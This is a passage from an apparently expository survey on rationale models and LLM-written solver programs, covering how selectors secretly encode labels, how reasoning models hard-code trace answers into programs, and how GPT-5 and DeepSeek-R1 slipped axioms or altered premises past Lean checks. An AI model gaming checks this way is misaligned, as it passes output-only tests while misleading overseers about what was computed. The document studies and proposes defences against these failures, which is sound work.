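One could try to explain the selector's choice by splitting the selector into two modules. The first would pick some words from the text, and the second would choose the rationale from those words alone. Those words would explain the second module's choice, but the first module's choice would still be unexplained, and splitting that module would raise the same problem.

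Dai and Goebel pair selectors for a different purpose, training small systems to match large ones. In one example, a film review's negative description of a television adaptation misled the small system until it learned from the large system's rationales. The small selector now chooses better because it learned from the large one, but nothing explains the large one's choice.

The regress ends at a stage that people can understand directly. A simple final rule like the one in FRESH isn't enough, because it uses scores from a neural network. A selector that kept every word on a published list of words of praise and criticism would end it. "Disappointed" would be in the rationale because it is on the list, regardless of the rest of the review. But this selector would drop the "not" from "not disappointed" unless the list included "not", and its designers would have to know in advance which words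 matter.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the selector should be understandable. Everyone already accepts that the predictor may be a black box, so if the selector is one too, it is unclear what makes the system interpretable. They also note that no standard method exists for interpreting the neural selectors in common use.

### Letting the selector see only what it has shown

Another way out is to limit what the selector knows. In *information pursuit*, the system starts with a fixed set of questions about the input, such as a patient's symptoms, and asks them one at a time. *Interpretable by Design* (2022) presents the resulting chain of questions and answers as the explanation. At each step, the system asks the question q that maximises

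I(q(X); Y | history)

This is the information gain, or how much the answer to q is expected to reduce uncertainty about the label Y, given the answers so far. The system stops when it is confident enough to predict.

Each choice depends only on answers that the reader can also see. The first question is the same for every input, and troponin can't influence which image the system examines unless the system has already asked about it. The rule for choosing also has a clear meaning, but systems usually have to approximate it. *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to pick the next question directly, so a reader knows what the network is supposed to maximise and which answers it was given, but not exactly how it chose.

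*Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) applies the approach to language models. It requires a set of questions whose answers together contain everything in the text that bears on the label, and such a set is hard to write. If a question is as broad as "Is the reviewer disappointed?", some model has to read the full review to answer it, and that model then makes the hidden judgement. Choosing one step at a time can also miss features that are useful only for guiding later choices, since they may offer little information gain by themselves.

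A similar restriction is possible without a list of questions. *From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) describes a method by Oosterhuis and colleagues (2024) in which the selector chooses features step by step, with access only to those it has already selected. Vandenhirtz and Vogt's own system, which works on images, has a weaker safeguard. It reveals more of a picture until the classifier is certain enough of some class, whichever class that is. They argue that if the system fixed the class first and then looked for a matching mask, it would no longer be truthful to say that the prediction came from that mask. The safeguard covers only how much of the picture the classifier receives, because the network that chooses the regions still receives all of it.

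## When the rationale carries the answer as a code

Jethani and colleagues trained a selector and a predictor together to recognise handwritten digits. The selector could keep only one of the 784 pixels in each image. The predictor named the correct digit from that one pixel 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with 97.8 per cent for a network that received whole images.

The brightness of one pixel is far too little information to tell ten digits apart, so the predictor was relying on the pixel's position. The selector had the whole image, so it could work out the digit and then keep a pixel at a position that the predictor had learned to associate with that digit. This is *encoding*, in which the choice of parts conveys information about the answer beyond what the parts themselves contain. The system still met the design's guarantee, since the predictor received only one pixel and its position.

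### Ten digits, ten positions

Lemma 1 in the same paper shows that joint training can favour such a code. The best solution selects at most one feature per input when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and the penalty grows with every feature selected.

Suppose the two networks use the first ten pixels of the top row as a code. The selector keeps the first pixel for a 0, the second for a 1, and so on up to the tenth for a 9. These pixels are blank background in almost every image, but the lemma assumes that hidden pixels carry a special marker, so the predictor can always find the visible one and match its position to a digit. The predictions are then perfect. The length penalty, which was meant to keep rationales concise, favors this code over any solution that shows more pixels, because the extra pixels raise the penalty without improving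 accuracy.

The proof works by counting masks. The selector needs ten different masks to encode one of ten digits, and there are 785 masks that keep at most one of 784 pixels. If it may keep two, there are 307,721. A further lemma uses the extra masks to handle uncertain labels, with each mask standing for a set of probabilities, such as 70 per cent for a 4 and 30 per cent for a 9. Short texts also have enough masks. A ten-word review has eleven that keep at most one word, and a positive-or-negative label needs only two.

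As with control-flow features, training may not reach the best solution. In the digit experiment, the one-pixel limit also meant that high accuracy was possible only with a code. But the researchers chose that limit by trying several sizes and taking the smallest that kept accuracy within five points of the full-image network. That sounds like a sensible way to get a concise explanation, and it was not meant to provoke a code.

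Current training objectives, such as the one Dai and Goebel used in 2026, also allow the rationale to carry the answer as a code, since a code can be both accurate and short. The digit system is a counterexample to Brinner and Zarrieß's claim that training the selector to help the predictor ensures "that words indicative of the correct class are selected".

### Codes, hidden decisions and correlations in the data

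A dominant selector, like the one that passed "disappointed" to the predictor because of "Iran", also settles the answer in advance. But a person would still take "disappointed" as a sign of a negative review, and so would a predictor that had never encountered this selector, although with less confidence. By contrast, nobody could infer a digit from a blank pixel without knowing the code.

A rationale can also predict well because of a correlation in the data, such as when a hospital's name predicts cancer. That correlation exists before anyone trains a selector, and a reader who sees the name learns what the prediction was based on. The blank pixel isn't correlated with any digit until the selector creates the correlation.

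Giving each rationale to a predictor trained without the selector distinguishes these cases. The predictor still gets the answer from the hospital's name, does less well with "disappointed", and fails with the blank pixel. Most methods for detecting codes build on this comparison.

### Full stops and commas

For text, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) calls this problem *degeneration*. In its simplest example, the selector keeps only the first word of every negative text and only the last word of every positive one. The rationale is as short as possible and predicts the label perfectly, but it doesn't explain the label. The selector could equally keep a full stop for one label and a comma for the other.

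Yu and colleagues also show a real case, a negative beer review in which the reviewer complains of sediment and says that the beer looks "pretty gross, actually, like swamp water". One of their systems reduced the review to ". looks", "no" and "no". In this system, a classifier predicted the label from the full text and passed its prediction to the selector, which was meant to help the selector find relevant words. Yu and colleagues point out that this also makes degeneration worse, because a selector that already has the answer only needs to transmit it.

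Their remedy was the second predictor described earlier, which predicts the label from the words left out of the rationale. When the rationale is a code, the real evidence remains in those words, and this predictor can use it. On the swamp-water review, the full system kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

### Traces of a code in ordinary systems

Jacovi and Goldberg use the name *Trojan explanation* for an explanation that carries information in a way its readers would not expect. In highlighted text, they describe three forms:

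- The pattern of marks gives away the label, for instance by falling at the beginning or the end of the text.
- Some arbitrary property of the marked words does so, such as the number of capital letters.
- One label becomes the default. If the selector shows sports words for sport and business words for business, it can show anything else for politics, and the predictor will answer "politics" because no other label fits.

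To look for the first form, they trained a classifier to guess a system's decision from the mask, without any words. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in per cent. A dash means they could not get a system or classifier to train properly.

| Texts | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
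| Product reviews (Elec) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| News stories (AG News) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Medical trials (Evidence Inference) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| Newsgroup posts (20News) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |

For the second form, the classifier received only the length of the selected text and its numbers of capital letters, commas, full stops and a few other characters. The baseline was the same counts from the full text, because punctuation alone can hint at a label. On IMDB, the full-text counts gave 51.2 per cent, the counts from the 2016 system's rationales 57.8 per cent, and those from FRESH 52.5 per cent. Counts from the selected text scored higher than full-text counts for every system and dataset that the researchers could test.

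Results above chance prove that the mask, or the punctuation, contains information about the decision, but not that the predictor used it, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. If people tend to praise a film at the start of a review and complain at the end, a selector that marks the relevant text without encoding the answer will still mark different places in positive and negative reviews, and a classifier can pick up the difference.

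The FRESH results suggest that this happens. FRESH trains its parts separately, so they cannot have developed a code together, yet the classifier scores above chance on its masks for all six datasets. On IMDB, the classifier beats chance by 4 points for FRESH and by 19 for the jointly trained 2016 system. That gap is suspicious, but the two systems also choose their words by different methods, and on the medical trials the excess is larger for FRESH. A result at chance would not rule out a code either, since the classifier might have missed a subtler pattern. To find out whether a predictor uses the mask, one could move the same words to other positions and check whether its answer changes.

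### How a selector creates a correlation

Liu and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that a selector can create a misleading correlation even in clean data. In their example, which they admit is cherry-picked, the system kept only a full stop from a positive beer review.

A small example shows how this could come about. Take 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, all of which contain both a full stop and a comma. A full stop then says nothing about the label:

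P(positive | the review contains a full stop) = 0.5

Early in training, a nearly random selector happens to keep the full stop in 600 positive reviews and 400 negative ones, and the comma in the rest. Among the rationales that the predictor receives,

P(positive | the selector kept the full stop) = 600/1,000 = 0.6

The predictor learns to give "positive" a higher probability when it receives a full stop. The selector can then lower the prediction error by keeping full stops in positive reviews and commas in negative ones, so training makes it do this more often. Once it keeps a full stop in 900 positive reviews and 100 negative ones, a full stop indicates a positive review with probability 0.9, even though the reviews have not changed.

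Liu and colleagues support the argument with an experiment on the smell aspect of beer reviews. They trained a selector to keep about 10 per cent of each text but did not reward it for accurate predictions, so its choices were effectively random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full texts reached about 58 per cent on the same fragments, so they concluded that the fragments contain little sentiment.

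The experiment shows that a predictor readily learns from meaningless patterns, but it is weaker evidence about selectors. This selector had no incentive to favour one label, and the predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests it had largely memorised its training fragments. The 58 per cent may also understate how informative the fragments are, because a predictor trained on full texts may do poorly when nine tenths of the words are missing.

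#### Attacking the predictor

Their remedy is the hostile selector described in the previous section. In the example, it would find the full stops in the negative reviews, and the predictor would train on them with a target of 0.5.

If the hostile selector picks the full stop in all 1,000 negative reviews, the predictor receives a full stop 2,000 times: 900 times with a target of 1, 100 times with a target of 0, and 1,000 times with a target of 0.5. Its error is lowest when it outputs the average, (900 + 0 + 500)/2,000 = 0.7. The hostile selector cannot pick praise that never appears in negative reviews, so the predictor can still output nearly 1 for that praise. The full stop still works as a code for "positive", since 0.7 is closer to 1 than to 0, but the ordinary selector now does better by choosing the praise.

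Adding the hostile selector to the 2016 framework improved agreement with human annotation in all nine beer experiments, by 0.9 to 9.0 F1 points. On hotel service, F1 rose from 33.5 to 47.1. These scores measure plausibility, and each text result comes from a single random seed. The success rate of the attacks is more direct evidence. The hostile selector often reversed the label against the ordinary system, but after the new training it succeeded about half the time, no better than guessing. The predictor had trained against this kind of attack, so another attacker might still find a pattern that works.

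### A predictor that never learned the code

Jethani and colleagues' method, EVAL-X, tests for codes with a separate evaluator trained on random selections of pixels. Each pixel has a 50 per cent chance of staying visible whatever the digit is, so the positions of the visible pixels carry no information about the answer, and the evaluator has to learn from their values. A model trained on full images would be a poor choice because an image with most of its pixels hidden is unlike anything in its training, and so would a model trained on the selector's own rationales, because it could learn the code from them.

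The comparison covered two published methods of joint training, L2X and INVASE, and a third, BASE-X, built as a control. The fourth method, REAL-X, trains its predictor in the same way as the evaluator. The table gives accuracy on handwritten digits in per cent.

| Method | Its own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
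| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

For L2X, the evaluator did barely better than guessing among ten digits. BASE-X also showed signs of a code, keeping few or no pixels for some digits, such as 1 and 7. REAL-X kept pixels along the strokes or in places that help distinguish the digits.

INVASE's drop to 50.3 needs a different explanation. Jethani and colleagues report that INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, and a selection that never changes can't carry a code. If the pixels were nearly constant, much of the drop must be the evaluator's own error. EVAL-X was trained on scattered halves of images, so it may be less accurate on other patterns. The researchers also tested EVAL-X on data with only eleven features, training a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible selections. EVAL-X came within 0.027 of those models on a quality score with a maximum of 1, but the same test is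 infeasible for 784 pixels because there are too many possible selections.

The same pattern appeared on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart and about half the patients had one. The jointly trained systems were right at least 73 per cent of the time with their own predictors, but 52 to 54 per cent under EVAL-X. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

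### Encoding as conditional dependence

In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define encoding by comparing the two kinds of predictor. They imagine a system that tells pneumonia from a common cold. It shows the patient's height if the full record points to pneumonia, and hair colour if it doesn't. Neither has anything to do with pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can tell the diagnosis from which one is shown.

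Let v be a set of positions in the input and a the values found there. Write E_v = 1 if the selector chose exactly that set. The rationale encodes if, for more than a negligible share of inputs,

P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

The right-hand side is the probability of label y for all inputs with those values. The left-hand side is the same probability for only those inputs where the selector chose to show the values. If the two sides differ, the choice carries information about the label. In the full-stop example, the two sides are 0.9 and 0.5.

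This definition covers more than private codes. For the word "disappointed" in the Iran example, the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, so a dominant selector also encodes. So does a system that uses a troponin level to choose between showing a heart image and a chest X-ray but doesn't show the level itself. The breadth is useful because all these rationales leave out evidence that guided the selection. Puli and colleagues show that a rationale that doesn't encode contains every informative input its selection depended on. Such a rationale partly explains the selector, because readers can see the evidence that guided the choice, though not how the selector used it.

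#### Three coins

Puli and colleagues then ask whether existing scores rank rationales correctly. Their test case is equivalent to three fair coins, A, B and C. If C lands heads, the label copies A, and otherwise it copies B, with a 10 per cent chance of error either way. A selector is encoding if it shows whichever of A or B the label copies but doesn't show C. Someone who knows only that A landed heads should give "heads" a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. But this selector shows A only when C lands heads, so the true probability is 0.9.

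ROAR, an older score, removes the rationale and trains a new model on what remains. The worse that model does, the better the rationale scores. Here the encoding rationale gets the best possible score, because once the coin that counts is removed, the other two carry no information about the label.

EVAL-X is better but still not good enough. One version of its score is the average log probability the evaluator gives the true label, so a perfect score is 0. The encoding rationale scores 0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 = −0.44. The table compares it with three rationales that don't encode, assuming a perfect evaluator.

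| What the selector shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, and whichever of A and B counts | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Whichever of A and B counts, alone | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always A | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always C | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues prove that a rationale with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes, and the rationale in the first row is an example. But the encoding rationale scores higher than two that don't encode. If the selector may show only one coin, it can't use the first row's rationale, and the highest-scoring option left is to encode. Such limits are common because people want short explanations.

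Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from EVAL-X. The penalty is the information that the selector's choice adds about the label once the shown values are known, multiplied by a large constant (20 in their experiments). In the coin example the choice adds about 0.10, so the penalty is about 2.03. To estimate this information, they train a classifier to predict whether the selector chose a particular set, with and without the label. If the label improves the prediction, the choice adds information. With a large enough constant and accurate estimates, every encoding rationale scores below every non-encoding one. For two equally common labels the dividing line is −0.69, the score for guessing. They warn that poorly trained models can produce wrong scores.

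They applied the score to REAL-X, the method designed to prevent encoding, and let it select only one feature. On simulated data much like the coins, REAL-X made the same choice as the encoding selector for at least 80 per cent of inputs. On pictures of cats and dogs, where the colour of one part determined which of two animals set the label, it did so every time. REAL-X prevents codes made of blank pixels because its predictor has to learn from values, but its selector can still base a choice on a feature that it leaves out because the length limit has no room for it.

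#### Rationales from a language model

Puli and colleagues also tested the language model Llama 3. They wrote short reviews that described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another. Each review ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked the model to judge the writer's opinion of the film and pick out the words that mattered, and they explicitly asked for every word on which it had based its selection.

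For a review that described a "resplendent" day and a "hollow" film, the model selected "hollow". When the closing sentence swapped the adjectives, it selected "resplendent". In more than 70 per cent of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence that determined which adjective that was. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69.

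This is encoding only in the broad sense, because the chosen words were real evidence and the omission resembles that of the troponin level. The reviews were also artificial, with just two templates. Still, the model usually failed to include everything relevant when instructed to, so a request in the prompt is not a reliable safeguard.

### Hiding the claim

Holvoet's *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, provides the strongest evidence of a code in text. The thesis uses FEVER, where a system must decide whether a Wikipedia passage supports or refutes a claim. This is impossible without knowing the claim, and a BERT model trained on the passages alone reached only 53 per cent accuracy on the validation data, where guessing gives about 50. With both claim and passage, BERT reached 93 per cent.

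Holvoet then trained select-then-predict systems, with BERT as both selector and predictor, and added a penalty for every word selected from the claim. The best of these systems selected no words from the claim and still reached 82 per cent accuracy. Its predictor received only a few words of the passage, and the whole passage alone gives 53 per cent accuracy, so nearly all the accuracy above that must have come from how the selector chose those words. The BERT model trained on full texts reached 49 per cent on the same rationales.

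One claim was that Papua comprised all of Indonesian New Guinea. The rationale consisted of "papua" six times, "guinea" twice, "indonesia", "indonesian", and markers that separate parts of the input. The predictor correctly answered that the passage supported the claim.

The penalty pushed these systems towards a code, so they show what the design permits. Holvoet also trained fourteen systems without the penalty, varying only the random starting point and whether they selected 10 or 20 per cent of the text. They selected between 2 and 94 per cent of the claim. Some that selected only 2 to 4 per cent of it still reached 85 or 86 per cent accuracy on the validation data. These systems had apparently learned to encode the answer even without the penalty, and this could not be seen from their accuracy.

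Holvoet measures the problem by the difference in accuracy between a system's own predictor and the independent BERT model on the same rationales. The independent model is at some disadvantage because it was trained on full texts, but it can handle fragments, reaching 84 per cent accuracy on rationales that included 90 per cent of the claim. The difference was 33 percentage points for the best systems trained to avoid the claim. For systems trained normally, it averaged 21 points when they selected 10 per cent of the text and 11 points when they selected 20 per cent.

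Results were weaker on a second dataset, MultiRC. Systems that selected no part of the question or the proposed answer scored 58 to 60 per cent on the validation data, and the independent model scored 52 to 55 per cent on their rationales. All the experiments used a single select-then-predict architecture, so they don't show how common the behaviour is in others.

Holvoet looked for the code but did not find it. Reading the rationales revealed no pattern that separated the two labels, and a standard method for estimating each word's contribution needed too much computation to give reliable results. Holvoet suggests that the label is probably encoded in the mask.

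Discouraging the code was easier than reading it. Holvoet added a training loss that penalises any difference between the outputs of the system's predictor and those of the independent model on the same rationale, and so penalises a code that only the system's predictor can use. The average difference in accuracy fell from 21 points to 8 with 10 per cent of the text selected, and from 11 to 3 with 20 per cent, while the best systems remained about as accurate as before. All of these systems selected at least 60 per cent of the claim. The loss gives much less protection against a dominant selector, because the independent model would also take "disappointed" as a sign of a negative review.

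## When the translator solves the problem or changes it

A translator that has already worked out the answer can write it directly into the program, whereas a selector can convey it only through which input words it selects. The translator can also write a program for a different problem from the one in the question. In both cases, the solver runs the program correctly and the design's guarantee holds.

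The seating puzzle shows what can go wrong. Ann had to sit to the left of Bob, and Cy could not have chair 1, so the imperative program printed the first seating that passed the test `ann < bob and cy != 1`. Here are three faulty versions:

| Change to the program | Output (Ann, Bob, Cy) | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The test becomes `ann > bob and cy != 1` | 2 1 3 | The program solves a different puzzle |
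| The whole program becomes `print(1, 2, 3)` | 1 2 3 | The translator solved the puzzle itself |
| The test becomes `ann < bob` | 1 2 3 | Cy's condition is missing, but the answer happens to be right |

Python runs all three programs without reporting an error. Someone who checked only the answers would reject the program that gives the seating 2 1 3 and accept the other two.

### Solving the problem in the reasoning trace

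Amonkar and colleagues measured how often reasoning models solve a problem before they write the program. They define *solver-like behavior* as text in the reasoning trace that assigns, tests or rules out values for the unknowns. In the seating puzzle, trying Ann in chair 1 would count, but planning the code or restating that Cy can't have chair 1 would not.

They took 100 problems from each of four datasets:

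- Calendar Scheduling asks for a time when everyone is free.
- Meeting Planning asks for a route through a city that meets as many friends as possible.
- ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles about who owns which pet or lives in which house.
- BlocksWorld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges a set of blocks.

Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-OSS-120B translated every problem twice, once into Python and once into a declarative language (PDDL for BlocksWorld, Z3 for the rest). DeepSeek-V4-Flash used only one language per dataset, because the model behind its online service changed during the study. This produced 2,000 traces, each followed by a program. The researchers needed complete traces, so they could not include closed models such as Claude or Gemini, which return at most a summary of their reasoning.

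The traces were too long to label by hand, so another language model, Gemma 4 31B, labelled them paragraph by paragraph. It agreed with a human annotator, who had not seen its labels, on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

In one problem, Emily, Melissa and Frank need to meet for half an hour on a Monday, and Frank does not want to meet after 9:30. GPT-OSS first restated the schedules, which is part of a translator's job. It then checked who was free early in the morning, found that 9:00 to 9:30 was the only possible slot, and wrote that down as the answer. After that it wrote a program that tried every possible starting minute and printed the same slot.

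Solver-like behavior appeared in 85 per cent of the traces and took up 24 per cent of all the reasoning. In 77 per cent of the traces, it reached a complete answer. This happened even though the prompts for Python and Z3 included instructions to let the program solve the problem. The average amount of solver-like behavior rose from about 3,900 tokens per trace in the smallest third of the Meeting Planning problems to about 11,000 in the largest third, although a solver is most useful on large problems.

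Models did more of the solving themselves when they wrote Python than when they wrote in the declarative languages, and the gap was widest on Meeting Planning. In Z3 the solver finds the order in which to visit friends, while in Python the model has to program the search for that order. Amonkar and colleagues suggest that models do more solving when the language leaves more of the search to them.

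Most of this effort was redundant. When a trace contained solver-like behavior, the program still computed the answer from scratch in 89 per cent of cases for DeepSeek and 77 per cent for the other two models. The extra work had no detectable effect on accuracy. Traces without any of it led to correct programs 9 percentage points less often, but mainly because more of those programs crashed. Working through a problem may therefore help a model write code that runs.

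### Programs that contain the answer

Of the 2,000 programs, 1,791 ran. In 163 of these, the model had copied some or all of the trace's answer into the program instead of having the program compute it. The table breaks down the programs and shows how they performed when the trace's answer was wrong.

| Kind of program | Number | How it gets its answer | Correct when the trace was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
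| Hard-coded | 47 | Prints the answer from the trace | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | 88 | Computes an answer around decisions made in the trace | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | 28 | Searches, but in an order or with a tie-break chosen to return the trace's answer | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | 1,628 | Searches under all the conditions | 32% of 84 |

One hard-coded program answers a question about meeting a friend called Robert. GPT-OSS calculated in its trace when to leave, how long the journey would take and when the meeting would end. The program just prints a list of finished sentences, ending with "You meet Robert from 11:15AM to 1:15PM". It doesn't add up travel times or check any conditions.

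This is the `print(42)` case from the discussion of the guarantee, observed in practice. The reasons for the answer are in the trace, which the guarantee does not cover.

The result of 0 out of 19 is expected, since a program that only prints the trace's answer is wrong whenever that answer is wrong. The figure for independent programs is more informative because it shows that a real search sometimes corrects a mistake in the trace. When the trace was right, all 26 hard-coded programs passed, and every kind of program was correct at least 93 per cent of the time. A test that checks only outputs therefore can't distinguish a hard-coded program from one that searches.

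It is hard to say how common hard-coding is in general, because GPT-OSS wrote 40 of the 47 hard-coded programs for a single task, Meeting Planning in Python, and most combinations of model and task produced none. Partly hard-coded programs were more common, and some were harmless. PDDL can't express certain numerical conditions in BlocksWorld, for instance, so the model has to work out what they imply before it writes the program.

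At least a reader can find these faults. Holvoet could not work out how rationales encoded the answer, but anyone who opens the program about Robert can see that it computes nothing. The fault is harder to recognise when the model has decided only part of the answer before the program runs. In one example, the code calculates every arrival time correctly but considers only the itinerary the model had chosen in its trace. A reader would have to check for missing itineraries to notice this.

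Of the 84 independent programs whose traces had reached a wrong answer, 37 also printed that same wrong answer. The judge may have missed some subtle copying. The model may also have misread the question and carried the misreading into both the trace and the program, in which case the solver correctly solved the wrong problem.

Comparing a program with its trace can reveal copying only if the trace contains what shaped the program. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that computation absent from the trace can determine the code a model writes, although they showed this only for a model specially trained to do it.

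### Hiding the values until the program runs

Amonkar and colleagues first tried to discourage solver-like behavior with two warnings in the prompt. One told the models not to work out the answer and then write code that just outputs it, and the other told them not to do any arithmetic with the given values. Each reduced the share of the trace spent on solving by about a quarter. GPT-OSS's 40 hard-coded programs for Meeting Planning fell to 0 with one warning and 1 with the other, but its partly fixed programs hardly declined overall, going from 11 to 15 and 7, respectively. The model had almost stopped printing finished itineraries, but it still sometimes chose the order of the friends in advance.

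They also put five problems into each prompt, expecting the model to design the program once and have less room to solve each problem. Solver-like text per problem fell by 62 per cent, but the rest of the reasoning shrank about as much, and accuracy fell by 5.9 points.

The remedy that worked was to hide every name, day, time and duration behind a placeholder until the program ran. A scheduling problem then looks something like this: Person1 and Person2 need to meet for D1 minutes on Day1, between T3 and T5. Person1 is free all day, and Person2 is busy from T3 to T2 and from T4 to T6. The numbering is shuffled, so T2 can be later than T3. The translator might write:

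```python
def minutes(name):
    hours, mins = VALUES[name].split(":")
    return 60 * int(hours) + int(mins)

busy = [("T3", "T2"), ("T4", "T6")]      # Person2's meetings
length = VALUES["D1"]
for start in range(minutes("T3"), minutes("T5") - length + 1):
    if all(start + length <= minutes(a) or start >= minutes(b) for a, b in busy):
        print(f"{start // 60}:{start % 60:02}")
        break
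```

`VALUES` is a table that the system supplies at run time. Suppose it contains these entries:

| T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | D1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | 9:00 | 11:00 | 17:00 | 12:30 | 30 |

The program tries each minute from 9:00 and prints 10:30, the start of the gap between Person2's two meetings. The model could not have written 10:30 into the program, because its input contained no times.

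The test covered Qwen and GPT-OSS on Calendar Scheduling and Meeting Planning, in both Python and Z3. The researchers compared each of the resulting 800 programs with the same model's program for the ordinary version of the problem. Solver-like text fell by 97 per cent, from an average of 2,820 tokens per problem to 78. The share of traces containing any such text fell from 94 to 15 per cent. The true reduction may be larger, because in these traces the judge often misclassified remarks about the program as attempts at a solution. On the same problems, the two warnings had cut solver-like text by 32 and 18 per cent.

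Accuracy rose by 2.6 points on average, which could be chance. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS on Meeting Planning in Python, from 66 to 82 per cent. Placeholders fixed 28 problems there, and in 13 of those the earlier program had copied something from its trace. GPT-OSS's reasoning became 31 per cent shorter, while Qwen's became 54 per cent longer, apparently because more of it went into making programs robust to values hidden from the model.

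The method works only when the values can be separated from the structure of the problem. In the seating puzzle, renaming Ann, Bob and Cy would hide almost nothing, since their seats follow from the conditions. ZebraLogic puzzles are similar, and the researchers did not try placeholders on them. The method also would not work for "Would a pear sink in water?", because the translator has to supply the densities itself. And it does not stop a model from leaving out one of Person2's meetings.

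### Translations that change the problem

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) studied whether language models misstate a problem when that makes it easier to solve. It used Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical assumptions, theorems and proofs. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, but it can't verify that the assumptions, called *axioms*, match an English text.

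Each of the 303 problems gives premises and a conclusion in English, and the task is to decide whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain given the premises. The two models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 (both from 2025), had to invent the vocabulary, turn the premises into axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, and then prove the theorem or its negation. If they could prove neither, they were to answer "uncertain".

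Kim and colleagues count a mistranslation as *gaming* if it lets a proof pass that a faithful translation would not have supported. The definition concerns the result, so it doesn't require judging what the model intended.

#### One pass, with and without pressure

In the first set of experiments, the model wrote everything in one pass. The prompt either let it choose its answer, told it which answer to prove, or told it which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. When the prompt named the answer, the researchers ran each problem twice, once for "true" and once for "false". A faithful translation can support only one of these unless the premises contradict each other, so two successful proofs are a warning sign.

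Lean accepted most of the code, and the models mostly resisted pressure to prove an assigned answer. They reported failure in 40 to 76 per cent of these cases, depending on the condition. When they could choose the answer, their "true" and "false" answers were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time. On FOLIO, the larger of the two datasets, the models proved both "true" and "false" for between 7 and 11 problems per condition, but most of these problems had faulty premises. For example, one set of premises states both that James works in the lab and that he doesn't. With the faulty problems removed, at most four were left.

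These figures fit the researchers' conclusion that there was no systematic gaming, but the hint may still have had some effect. A language-model judge examined 124 wrong answers and found an unfaithful translation behind 17 of the 49 given with the hint in the prompt, compared with 12 of the 75 given without it. Unfaithful translations are easier to find behind wrong answers, because the study's checks don't flag a mistranslation that leads to the right answer.

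#### Separating translation from proof

The second set of experiments split the work into two calls to the model. The first call produced the axioms and the theorem. The second received these, along with the English text, and was supposed to add only the proof. The two models went wrong in different places, although separating the stages might seem safer because the model commits to a translation before it tries to prove anything.

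GPT-5 added new axioms during the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs, although the prompt told it not to change them. The judge classified 105 of these cases:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| General knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| An axiom that contradicts the others, from which anything follows | 12 |
| A mistranslation | 2 |
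| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

It seems to have done this mainly as a last resort. Most of the affected problems had additions in only some runs, and those runs took more attempts to produce code that Lean accepted (2.06 on average, against 1.31 for runs without additions).

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms at the proof stage. Its errors were already in the translation.

#### The medals in Tokyo

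One problem shows both patterns. A premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics, which took place there. The conclusion is true, but the premise is about a place and the conclusion is about an event, so a proof needs a rule to connect them. Leaving out the lines that declare the names, a careful translation could look like this:

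```lean
axiom held : HeldIn LastOlympics Tokyo
axiom medals : WonMostIn US Tokyo
axiom bridge : ∀ c e p, HeldIn e p → WonMostIn c p → WonMostAt c e
theorem goal : WonMostAt US LastOlympics :=
  bridge US LastOlympics Tokyo held medals
```

The third line states that if an event took place somewhere, the country that won the most medals in that place won the most at that event. Lean then derives the conclusion from the three axioms.

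GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, as a statement about Tokyo, but left out the rule. At the proof stage it could not derive the conclusion, so it added the conclusion as an axiom, and Lean accepted the one-step proof. GPT-5 still answered "uncertain" and described the added axiom as not legitimate.

DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. In its trace, the model had written that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The proof passed, and the model answered "true".

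| Check | GPT-5's added axiom | DeepSeek-R1's altered premise |
|---|---|---|
| Lean checks the proof | Missed | Missed |
| Software compares the axioms before and after the proof stage | Caught | Missed |
| A language model compares the axioms with the English | Caught | Missed |
| Someone compares the answer with the answer key | Marked wrong | Marked right |

The last row shows a problem with judging these systems by accuracy, because the model that translated the premise faithfully was marked wrong and the one that altered it was marked correct.

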